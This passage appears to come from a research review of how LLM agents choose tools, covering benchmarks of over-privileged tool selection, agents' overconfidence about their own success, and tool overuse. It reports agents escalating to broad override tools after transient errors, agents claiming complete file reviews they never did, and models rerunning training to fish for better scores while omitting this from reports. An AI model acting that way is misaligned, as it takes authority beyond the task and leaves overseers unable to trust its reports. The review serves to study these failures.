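Yang and colleagues did not run a version without errors. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran one for three small models when they re-ran all 544 scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With errors, their rates of over-privileged selection were 56.6% and 63.4%, so errors cause most of the over-privileged selection in these two models.

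The researchers did not run the error-free version on the five larger models. A model's first call always comes before any error, so the table gives the first choice separately. It also gives Yang and colleagues' original rates where they tested the same model. All figures are percentages of scenarios run without an added safety instruction.

| Model | Broad tool first | Broad tool with a narrow one untried | Same measure, Yang and colleagues | Any broad tool in five turns |
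|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9 | 63.4 | – | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 56.6 | 64.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3 | 38.4 | 33.3 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0 | 18.6 | 31.8 | 62.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 12.9 | 55.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 |

The first column is the strongest evidence against a general preference for authority. Half the tools are broad, so a model with no preference would start with a broad tool half the time. These models did so between 0.2% and 12.9% of the time.

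The agents may have picked narrow tools because those tools' descriptions matched the request more closely, without weighing the risk at all. Blankenstein and colleagues found that, in real listings, similarity between a request and a tool's description was the best single predictor of the choice. For example, a request to update an employee's manager is closer to the description of a tool that does exactly that than to the description of one that runs a database override.

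The results in the last column are much less reassuring. Kimi K2.5 used a broad tool in 87.3% of scenarios, even though a second call to any of the narrow tools would have worked. It looks moderate on the original measure because it usually tried all three narrow tools once before turning to a broad one, and the measure stops counting at that point. OPUR is therefore better at measuring how hastily agents turn to broad tools than whether they use them unnecessarily.

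Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was low for a different reason. It typically tried each narrow tool once, received three errors, and reported the failure to the user. It completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. Stopping is safer than forcing a change through, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise a temporary fault and try again.

Such results can depend heavily on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the re-run. In the re-run, the model never used a broad tool after an error, and in 96 scenarios it called a tool that did not exist. Parkinson and colleagues treat its result as a measure of first choices only. For the other models, the rankings in the two studies mostly match, though the exact rates differ.

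### Broad tools that are easier to use

Models also make over-privileged choices in benchmarks without failures, so failures cannot explain all such choices. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose from lists without running anything. The lists covered email, online shopping and file management. In one task, a model chose a skill, a written procedure that tells an agent how to do a kind of job and what it may access. In the other, it received a skill and chose the tools to carry it out. The researchers assigned each skill and tool one of five levels of authority and hid these levels from the models.

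When a request made it nearly explicit how much authority the task needed, the models failed to choose a narrow enough skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases. The failure rate was 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording hinted at a wider scope than the task needed. It is hard to tell from the choice alone whether a model that interprets a vague request broadly is favouring more power or misreading the user.

In the tool-selection task, models may also choose broader tools because they are more convenient. Li, Yu and colleagues designed broad tools that need fewer inputs. For instance, a narrow tool might require a particular folder and file, while a broad one acts on everything. The models failed on 4.5% to 50.9% of plain requests, and on 75.0% to 97.8% of requests where a broader tool needed fewer inputs.

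The absolute rates should be read with some care because the tool-selection task counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even if it has little authority, and counts an empty answer as a failure. The requests also differ between conditions, so the inputs may not account for the whole rise. But the rate rises for all ten models, which fits what Li, Qiao and Gao found about input fields in ordinary tool listings. An agent that picks the tool with the fewest input fields will often end up with more authority than it needs, whether or not it prefers tools with more authority.

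### Which causes the evidence tests

Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent may take the route that looks easier, more flexible or more likely to succeed. They also propose that repeated failures erode its confidence in narrow tools. A further possibility is that agents give cost and risk too little weight. These causes can act together, and the rule for choosing tools helps to separate them. If two tools cost the same to call, the broad one is worth choosing only when

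(p_broad − p_narrow) × V > r,

where r is now the extra expected harm from using the broad tool.

Suppose V = 1, r = 0.10 and both tools have a success rate of 0.95. The agent should choose the narrow one. If that tool returns a connection error and the agent lowers its estimate for narrow tools to 0.80, the broad tool's apparent advantage is 0.15. This exceeds 0.10, so the agent escalates to the broad tool. The agent has taken the risk into account throughout, but has mistaken a temporary fault for a sign that narrow tools work less often. An agent that ignored risk would set r to zero and have no reason to start with the narrow tool unless something else in the listing favoured it.

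Yang and colleagues published model reasoning that gives some evidence that agents believe broad tools succeed more often. After an error in a publishing system, Qwen3-4B wrote that "maybe the admin override or superuser patch could work". This is an expectation about success, and it is reasonable if the override avoids the broken service. But it is a single case, and a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its choice. If models held this belief strongly before any failure, and little else affected their choices, they should have started with broad tools far more often than they did. None of these studies asked agents how likely they thought the broad tool and the narrower one were to succeed.

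Uncertainty alone would not make agents favour more powerful tools. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines routers, programs that decide which language model should answer a request. A router with random errors added to its scores chose the expensive model about half the time in close cases. It consistently preferred that model only when there was a small, steady bonus for models that had done better in the training data. Routers are not agents, but the same reasoning applies to both. A failed call may make an agent less sure of everything, but something else must make it favour the broad tool.

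It is easier to test whether agents ignore costs, because researchers can put a price on each tool. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave agents travel-planning tasks with a price list and several routes to the same result. On five-step tasks, GPT-5 exactly matched the cheapest route 95.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 59.8% and GPT-4o 13.7%. Some models clearly handle stated prices badly, but not all do.

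Agents that neglect cost do not always choose the stronger tool. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a local search cost 18 units and a deep-research tool cost 260. GPT-5.4 never used deep research in the 115 tasks that required it, and gave up on 45 of them. When its budget was raised from too little for the tool to more than enough, its use of stronger options rose from 0% to only 3%. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem: on tasks that a cheap search could solve, they overspent in 74% and 99% of cases respectively. GPT-5.4's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view that all agents favour more power than the task needs.

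Risk is harder to judge, since an agent usually has to infer it from a tool's description. Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents overlook this risk by labelling each tool with its level of authority and a cost from 1 to 10. Qwen3.5-397B's rate of premature escalation fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but its use of any broad tool fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Labels with irrelevant information did not reduce premature escalation in any model. Overlooking authority therefore seems to explain some of the premature escalation, but much less of the overall use of broad tools. Yang and colleagues also found that training two models to refuse harmful requests slightly lowered one model's OPUR and raised the other's, so a model that is cautious about harmful goals is not necessarily cautious in choosing tools.

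The effect of failures has the best support because of the error-free runs, but the suggestion that failures make agents lose confidence remains a conjecture. The system prompt in the re-run told agents that they could retry or try alternatives after a failure, so some of the escalation may just be agents switching tools. Only narrow tools ever failed, so the experiments also cannot show whether agents choose more powerful tools after a failure or simply abandon whichever tool failed. Making the broad tools fail first would separate these two explanations, especially if researchers also asked agents to estimate each tool's chance of success before and after the error.

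## The view that agents misjudge their own abilities

None of the studies of over-privileged choices asked agents how likely they were to succeed. Other researchers have asked agents this about their own work, and the agents usually overestimate their chances. On this view, that overconfidence is the source of poor decisions. An agent may understand a listing perfectly and still turn down a tool that would have helped, or take on a task it should have left alone, because it expects to do better than it will.

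Since about the time the first language-model agents appeared, researchers have suspected that they misjudge their own abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) listed "poor self-understanding" among the limits of agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude. Some of those agents killed their own process partway through a task, and others delegated work to a second agent without passing on the account credentials it needed. These observations came from 48 runs, in which nobody asked the agents to estimate their probability of success. Later studies did ask for such estimates, mostly on programming tasks, where automatic tests can show whether an attempt succeeded.

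### Estimates before any work

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked them to estimate their chance of solving each task in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making these estimates. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve a task before estimating its chance of success.

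Models with greater general ability were not reliably less overconfident or better at ranking tasks, though most models ranked them better than chance. Overconfidence shrank as models became more capable only in the Claude family. The more capable Claude models also seemed to rank tasks better, but most Claude models still ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models did. Because the models had no tools here, this experiment comes closest of the three to measuring p_self.

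Newer models make the same error. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three of these models to predict their success on command-line tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. GLM-5.2 is a large open model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The predictions in the table are the published success rates plus the published overconfidence, so they are approximate.

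| Model | Easier set: actual | Easier set: predicted | Harder set: actual | Harder set: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

On the easier set, the models' success rates differ by 31 points but their predictions differ by only 9. Qwen3.5-9B is the most overconfident mainly because it predicts nearly as much success as GLM-5.2 but achieves much less. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions do reflect difficulty to some extent, since it predicted an 18% chance on another task, which it solved once in 32 attempts.

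All three models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by 2 to 3 points less than their success rates fell. Even GLM-5.2's estimates are of limited use at face value. Their Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.21 on the easier set, while predicting 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20.

### Nine contracts

An inflated estimate does harm only if it changes a decision. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. The model stated its chance of success on each and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. A contract with success probability p is therefore worth, in dollars,

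p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1.

An agent that believes p is 0.7 expects to earn $0.40 from each contract, or $3.60 from nine. If the true value is 0.5, it earns nothing on average, and if the true value is 0.4, it loses an average of $0.20 per contract. The break-even point is 0.5, so overconfidence costs money only when the agent's belief is above that point and the true value is below it. The break-even point depends on the stakes. If a failure cost $4, the break-even point would be 0.8, and the same agent would rightly decline even though it was just as overconfident.

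The researchers gave each contract an even chance of being solvable. They built 512 sequences from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with one sequence for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts. An agent that accepts every contract or declines every contract earns zero on average, while one that always predicted correctly whether it would succeed would average $0.50 a contract.

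Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. At the ninth contract, every model's average prediction was still above 50%.

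The extra profit came mainly from declining more contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Declining more contracts can raise profit without any such improvement, because an agent that accepts everything isn't using its existing ability to rank tasks. Model A in the earlier table predicted a chance of success between 0.70 and 0.95 for each of its six tasks, so it would accept all six contracts, complete three and earn nothing. If it lowered each prediction by 0.325, the amount by which it was overconfident, only tasks 1, 2 and 3 would stay above 0.5. It would complete two of those, fail one and earn $1, out of a possible $3. An agent that couldn't rank tasks at all would gain nothing by declining more of them.

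The models had some help in learning this, because the prompt instructed them to treat an earlier failure as a sign of overconfidence and to be more judicious afterwards. An agent in ordinary use may get no such advice. The models also saw outcomes only for the contracts they accepted, so a model that declined too often would have had little chance to find out that it was doing so.

The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. Every model had solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, so a model could earn the maximum by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything particular about itself.

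### Whether decisions follow from the estimates

Correcting agents' estimates of their own abilities is useful only if agents act on those estimates. Barkan and colleagues used the contract data to test whether they do. For each level of earnings so far, w, they found the cut-off in a model's estimates, p_T(w), that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions, and the researchers conclude that the models decide roughly rationally given what they believe.

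The cut-offs also indicate how a model weighs gains against losses. At the cut-off it should be indifferent between accepting and declining, which means that the possible gain and the possible loss, each weighted by its probability, are equal. If u is the value it places on its earnings,

p_T(w) × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = [1 − p_T(w)] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

The scale is arbitrary, so u(0) can be 0 and u(1) can be 1. Suppose a model with no earnings accepts a contract only when its predicted probability of success is above 0.7. Then 0.7 = 0.3 × [0 − u(−1)], so u(−1) is about −2.3, and losing a dollar weighs 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which explains how a small fall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions could produce a large fall in the contracts it accepted.

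The evidence for rationality is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The models had to write the probability and then the decision on one line, which makes the decision more likely to match the probability. The researchers also checked that u rises with earnings, as it should for a rational agent, but the formula guarantees this whenever the cut-offs lie strictly between 0 and 1.

The prompt told the models to maximise profit, for which the right cut-off is 0.5. A model with a higher cut-off, such as 0.7, may be averse to losses, or it may be discounting its stated confidence because it has learned to treat that number as too high. These data can't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, the model's choices imply a more accurate belief than the one it states.

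### Estimates during and after the work

An agent should get better at predicting its success as it sees more of the task. In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated its chance of success after each call.

All ten models were overconfident, and most did not improve as the researchers had expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. In four of the ten models, confidence distinguished the tasks the model would complete from those it would fail significantly better after the work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models improved on this measure at first, as their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but then got worse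 because their confidence kept rising slowly on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, separated the estimate from the work. One agent attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that requires changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success at one of three stages:

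- Before the work, it could read the task and the code but not run anything.
- During the work, it saw what the first agent had done a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.
- After the work, it reviewed the proposed change to the code. In a second version of this review, the prompt told it to look for bugs and other problems first.

The table gives average predictions, with AUROC in brackets.

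| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Among predictions made after the work, Gemini's had the largest gap, at 77% predicted success against 22% actual success. Its 99% prediction beforehand was worse, because an agent that is nearly certain of success on every task can hardly rank tasks by how likely it is to succeed. In all three models, the reviewer that saw the finished change ranked tasks slightly less well than the one that saw only the task. With so few successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant.

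Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent put the chance of success at 45% before starting because it doubted that anyone could find the right setting name without outside documentation. After the work, the reviewer judged that the logic "seems sound" and put the chance at 82%, but the change failed.

The agents' confidence fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, which left it 10 points below its actual success rate. The drop barely helped predict whether an agent would succeed, because confidence fell by similar amounts on successes and failures. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more on the tasks it completed.

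Barkan and colleagues found the opposite for the Sonnet models, whose confidence rose as they worked. The two studies used different tasks, models and questions. In one, the working agent rated its own progress, while in the other, an observer received a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. Some of the apparent change in a model's self-assessment may be a response to how the researchers asked.

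More recent results are similarly mixed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. The models initially expected near-complete success, then lowered their estimates towards the actual result. They judged their success more accurately after the work than before it, but also more confidently, so they remained overconfident overall. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, whichever of three methods the researchers used to measure confidence.

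On long search tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence at the final step separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85, though early signals did not predict failure. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers scored only 0.51 to 0.58 on finished code. One likely reason is that an agent can often tell when a failed search has found nothing, whereas a wrong code change can look as complete as a right one.

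### What looking for faults changes

Asking the reviewer to find faults reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in all three of Kaddour and colleagues' models. It also changed what the reviewers examined. In one case, where the code change failed, an ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer traced where the new field went, found that a later function would drop it from the output, and gave the change a 25% chance.

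However, when most attempts fail, lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration even if the model has learned nothing about which attempts failed. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the prompt lowered estimates for successful and failed attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failures could mean that these two models found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

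For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction that rescales predictions to fit known outcomes improved calibration much more than the prompt did. Because the original predictions had an AUROC of 0.58, the correction mostly pulls them all towards the average success rate. A manager could use the corrected predictions to estimate how often the agent succeeds, but not to decide which of its changes to reject. The fault-finding review might help with that decision, at about twice the cost ($0.52 a task against $0.23).

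### Overstated reports are a different problem

An agent that wrongly predicts it will succeed can look, to a user, like one that reports work it never did. But the false report contradicts the agent's own record, so better forecasting would not necessarily prevent it.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reports directly. They asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as read. All the material fitted within the models' context windows.

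In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled the user least often, in 59% of its incomplete reviews, and the smallest GPT-5.6 model did so most often, in 96%. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

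These rates come from five demanding scenarios, which the researchers developed mainly by testing Claude Opus, so they are not estimates for agents in general. They also don't show that the agents intended to deceive. An agent might have lost track of what it had read, even though the record was still available to it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because graders can't always tell whether the agent did the work.

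A research test by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, shows more directly that an agent can write a misleading report without holding a mistaken belief. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a new training method. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs only to "fish for better checkpoints". Its final report gave this a brief mention, while Sol's left it out altogether.

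If training rewards an agent for presenting its work well, the agent may rate its work highly as part of that presentation, which makes its confidence after a task harder to measure. But this cannot be the whole explanation for overconfidence, since models are also overconfident before they have produced any work.

### When models underrate themselves

Underconfidence is less common in these studies, but Claude Opus 4.5's estimates three quarters of the way through a task are one example. Across all of Kaddour and colleagues' models and methods, 11% of the predictions for tasks that succeeded gave a chance of success below 30%, while 62% of those for tasks that failed gave a chance of 70% or higher. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes excessive caution in forecasting agents, including one running on Claude Opus 4.6. FutureSearch suggests that training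 against overconfidence may have made models reluctant to state conclusions that the evidence justified.

Whether a model looks overconfident also depends on how hard the test is. A model that predicts an 80% chance of success on every task will look overconfident on a benchmark where it succeeds 30% of the time, and underconfident on one where it succeeds 95% of the time. Researchers mostly choose benchmarks that current models often fail, which makes them more likely to find overconfidence. An agent's everyday work may include many easier tasks.

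An agent that overrates itself will tend to make too few tool calls, so overconfidence alone can't explain why some agents call tools they don't need, unless they overrate the tools even more. The SWE-bench studies can't settle this, because the agents used tools throughout and their estimates describe the model and its tools together.

### Self-knowledge or general optimism

These errors may not be about the self. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour less accurately than other models' answers about themselves did (0.24 against 0.35 on the paper's measure). Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well as asking it about itself, except that naming the model made its answers more flattering. If the same holds for ability, a small model would predict the success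 of a typical AI system and fall well short of it, which is roughly what Qwen3.5-9B did on the easier command-line tasks.

Models were also too confident in answers generally, and more so in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options to a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243% when the answer was presented as the user's, and to between 198% and 315% when it was presented as the model's own.

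Good ranking may also reflect less self-knowledge than it seems to. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two agents on simulated household tasks before any training on the outcomes of their runs. Early in a run, their confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, but for runs at the same task, the AUROC was only 0.61 for one agent and 0.46 for the other. Over whole runs, the number of steps taken so far separated success from failure better than the agents' stated confidence did.

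A model may have better information about its chances of answering correctly than its stated confidence conveys, and a differently worded question may get the model to report it. Across 12 models and 38 tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of the effort a task required and of their own ability predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks.

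## The view that agents know when they need a tool but are trained to call it anyway

Many agents call tools for work they can do unaided. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, and researchers disagree about what does. Some think the model misjudges its own knowledge and calls a tool because its estimate of p_self is too low. Others think the model's internal states distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, but that this information has little influence on whether it calls a tool. They often blame training that rewards correct answers without penalizing tool calls.

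### Counting unnecessary calls

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gave an early definition of tool overuse. The overuse rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without tools, multiplied by the share of those questions on which it calls at least one tool when tools are available. A model that solves 80% of questions alone and calls a tool on 60% of those has an overuse rate of 48%.

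Llama 3.1 8B's rate was above 50% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers also gave 50 problems that needed no tools to XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems built on GPT models, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 tool calls and AgentGPT made 16. Both took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

Qian and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognise when their own knowledge is enough, but some of the agents' tool calls don't look like attempts to fill a gap in knowledge. XAgent made 35 of its 44 calls to its file system, where it sometimes saved results redundantly, and AgentGPT once called a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer.

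The formula also leaves out underuse. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured both overuse and underuse. They asked each of four models every question ten times without tools, and counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it got at least one of the ten answers wrong. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a web search for 817 factual questions. The table gives each error as a share of all questions.

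| Model | Arithmetic: overuse | Arithmetic: underuse | Factual: overuse | Factual: underuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Underuse was more common than overuse in six of the eight cases, so these models don't generally call tools too often. However, the strict standard inflates underuse because it counts a model that is right nine times out of ten as needing a tool, even if a call would not be worthwhile.

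### Sorting questions by what the model can answer

If agents called tools because they needed them, they should make fewer calls on questions that are easier for them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using GSM8K and 60 much harder problems from the AIME, a school math competition. Each model attempted every problem 1,024 times without tools, and the researchers sorted the problems into eleven groups by the share of correct answers. Each model then attempted every problem eight times with a Python interpreter available.

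The number of tool calls did not consistently fall as accuracy without tools rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no calls on problems that they solved less than 20% of the time without tools. Tools helped Qwen3-8B most on problems that it solved 20% to 40% of the time without them, and tended to lower its accuracy on those it solved more than about 80% of the time.

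A simpler comparison on GSM8K covers more models. It splits the problems by whether the model got at least four of eight attempts right without tools.

| Model | Calls per problem, usually right alone | Calls per problem, usually wrong alone | Accuracy on the first group, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% → 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98% → 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99% → 94% |
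| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.92 | 99% → 98% |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 | 98% → 92% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B did call tools more often on problems they usually failed. Qwen3-8B's 0.56 calls on easy problems are hard to reconcile with the 2.2 in the other experiment, so it is uncertain how much the model overuses tools. The groups of hard problems are also small. Qwen3-8B usually failed only 45 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems.

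Zeng and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "knowledge epistemic illusion", in which models underestimate what they know. They never asked the models for an estimate, and models that do give estimates usually overrate themselves. The two findings can both hold if a model rates its chance of answering correctly about the same on every question, because it would then call the tool too often on easy questions and too rarely on hard ones. But a model that could tell easy questions from hard ones, and didn't use that information when deciding whether to call the tool, would produce the same pattern.

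### Reading the need for a tool from internal states

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues examined whether the hidden states of six Qwen and Llama models contain information about whether a tool is needed. Hidden states are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They built 15 kinds of single-step task at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, and a hard one for a fact about an invented place that only the tool can supply.

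1. The model attempted 900 training tasks without tools. If it failed a task, the researchers labelled it as needing a tool.
2. They recorded the model's hidden states at the last token of each task, just before it would start to write.
3. They fitted a linear probe, which predicts the need for a tool from a weighted sum of those numbers: p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list of hidden-state values, w and b are fitted to the labels, and σ converts the sum to a probability.
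4. They tested the probe on 2,250 new tasks.

The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B, where 0.5 would be chance.

The models' behaviour was much less selective. With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, although it can solve about three-quarters of them unaided. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls, but it needed many of them because it can solve only 37% of the easy tasks unaided. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks, and lowered accuracy on the hard ones by an average of 11 points.

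Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe's reading could improve the model's choice of whether to call a tool. They used the reading to write the first sentence of the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average, though Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 10 points of accuracy.

The probe clearly finds useful information, but that information may be about the question rather than the model's knowledge of itself. Hidden states also encode the question, so a probe could predict failure from the size of the numbers alone, since multiplying two trillion-scale numbers looks different from 20 + 20. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. On six sets of ordinary search questions, where the wording gives fewer clues to difficulty, probes for Qwen3-4B had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.84. One test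 would be to predict one model's failures from another model's hidden states. If that worked just as well, the signal would be about the question and not the model.

The model's answers also contained much of this information when it was asked directly. In one comparison, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task alone and used its answer to choose its opening sentence. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1% with this method and 90.4% with the probe. The gap between this model's answers and its tool calls may therefore matter more than the gap between its hidden states and its answers.

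Cheng and colleagues fitted a second probe to predict whether the model would actually call the tool. In the final layers at the last token, which determine what the model writes next, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. Moving the hidden state along the need probe's direction would therefore barely change the call probe's prediction. They conclude that most errors arise between recognising the need and acting on it.

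Another of their tests measures the need probe's accuracy more cleanly. On questions that were not used to train the probe, they forced the model to call a tool exactly when the probe indicated a need, so any remaining errors came from the probe. The last column below is the error rate of a model that never calls a tool, calculated from the full set of questions.

| Model and questions | Model's own choices | Following the probe | Never calling |
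|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 38% | 15% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 29% | 16% | 28% |

For Llama, the probe does far better than any fixed policy could. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, never using the calculator would give most of the improvement, and that requires no self-knowledge.

### Judgments that agents state and do not follow

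Some agents keep calling a tool even though they say its results are useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* describes seven agents that answered two-step factual questions with a search tool, which the researchers sometimes broke so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. When asked, the agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the agents each stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

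These agents often kept searching even when their own estimates indicated that another search would not pay off. Llama 3.1 8B answered immediately at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured doing so. The basic prompt didn't mention that searches were limited or that failing to answer counted as a wrong answer, which may have made searching seem to have no downside. When the prompt included both facts, the smaller models mostly waited until their last permitted action to answer. Without these additions, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

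How often a model calls a tool can also change when its need for the tool stays the same. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave a DeepSeek model a list showing which key opened a door, along with an optional tool that only repeated the list. The model used the tool first in 14 of 48 sessions, and in three of those it had already named the right key. When a short exchange about penguins being birds came before the task, it never used the tool first. The door opened in every session. The result comes from one model in one artificial task, but the model's knowledge of the keys can't explain the difference.

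### Answers lost when a tool is available

An unneeded tool can do harm even if the agent doesn't call it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 simple questions in ten subjects and paired each subject with a tool that could not answer its questions. For example, a model asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather might have a tool for current weather. Six models answered each question without the tool, with it available, and with it available after they had used it for an earlier request. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers.

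| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool | Unneeded tool, after earlier use | Called the unneeded tool (second condition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 7.8% |
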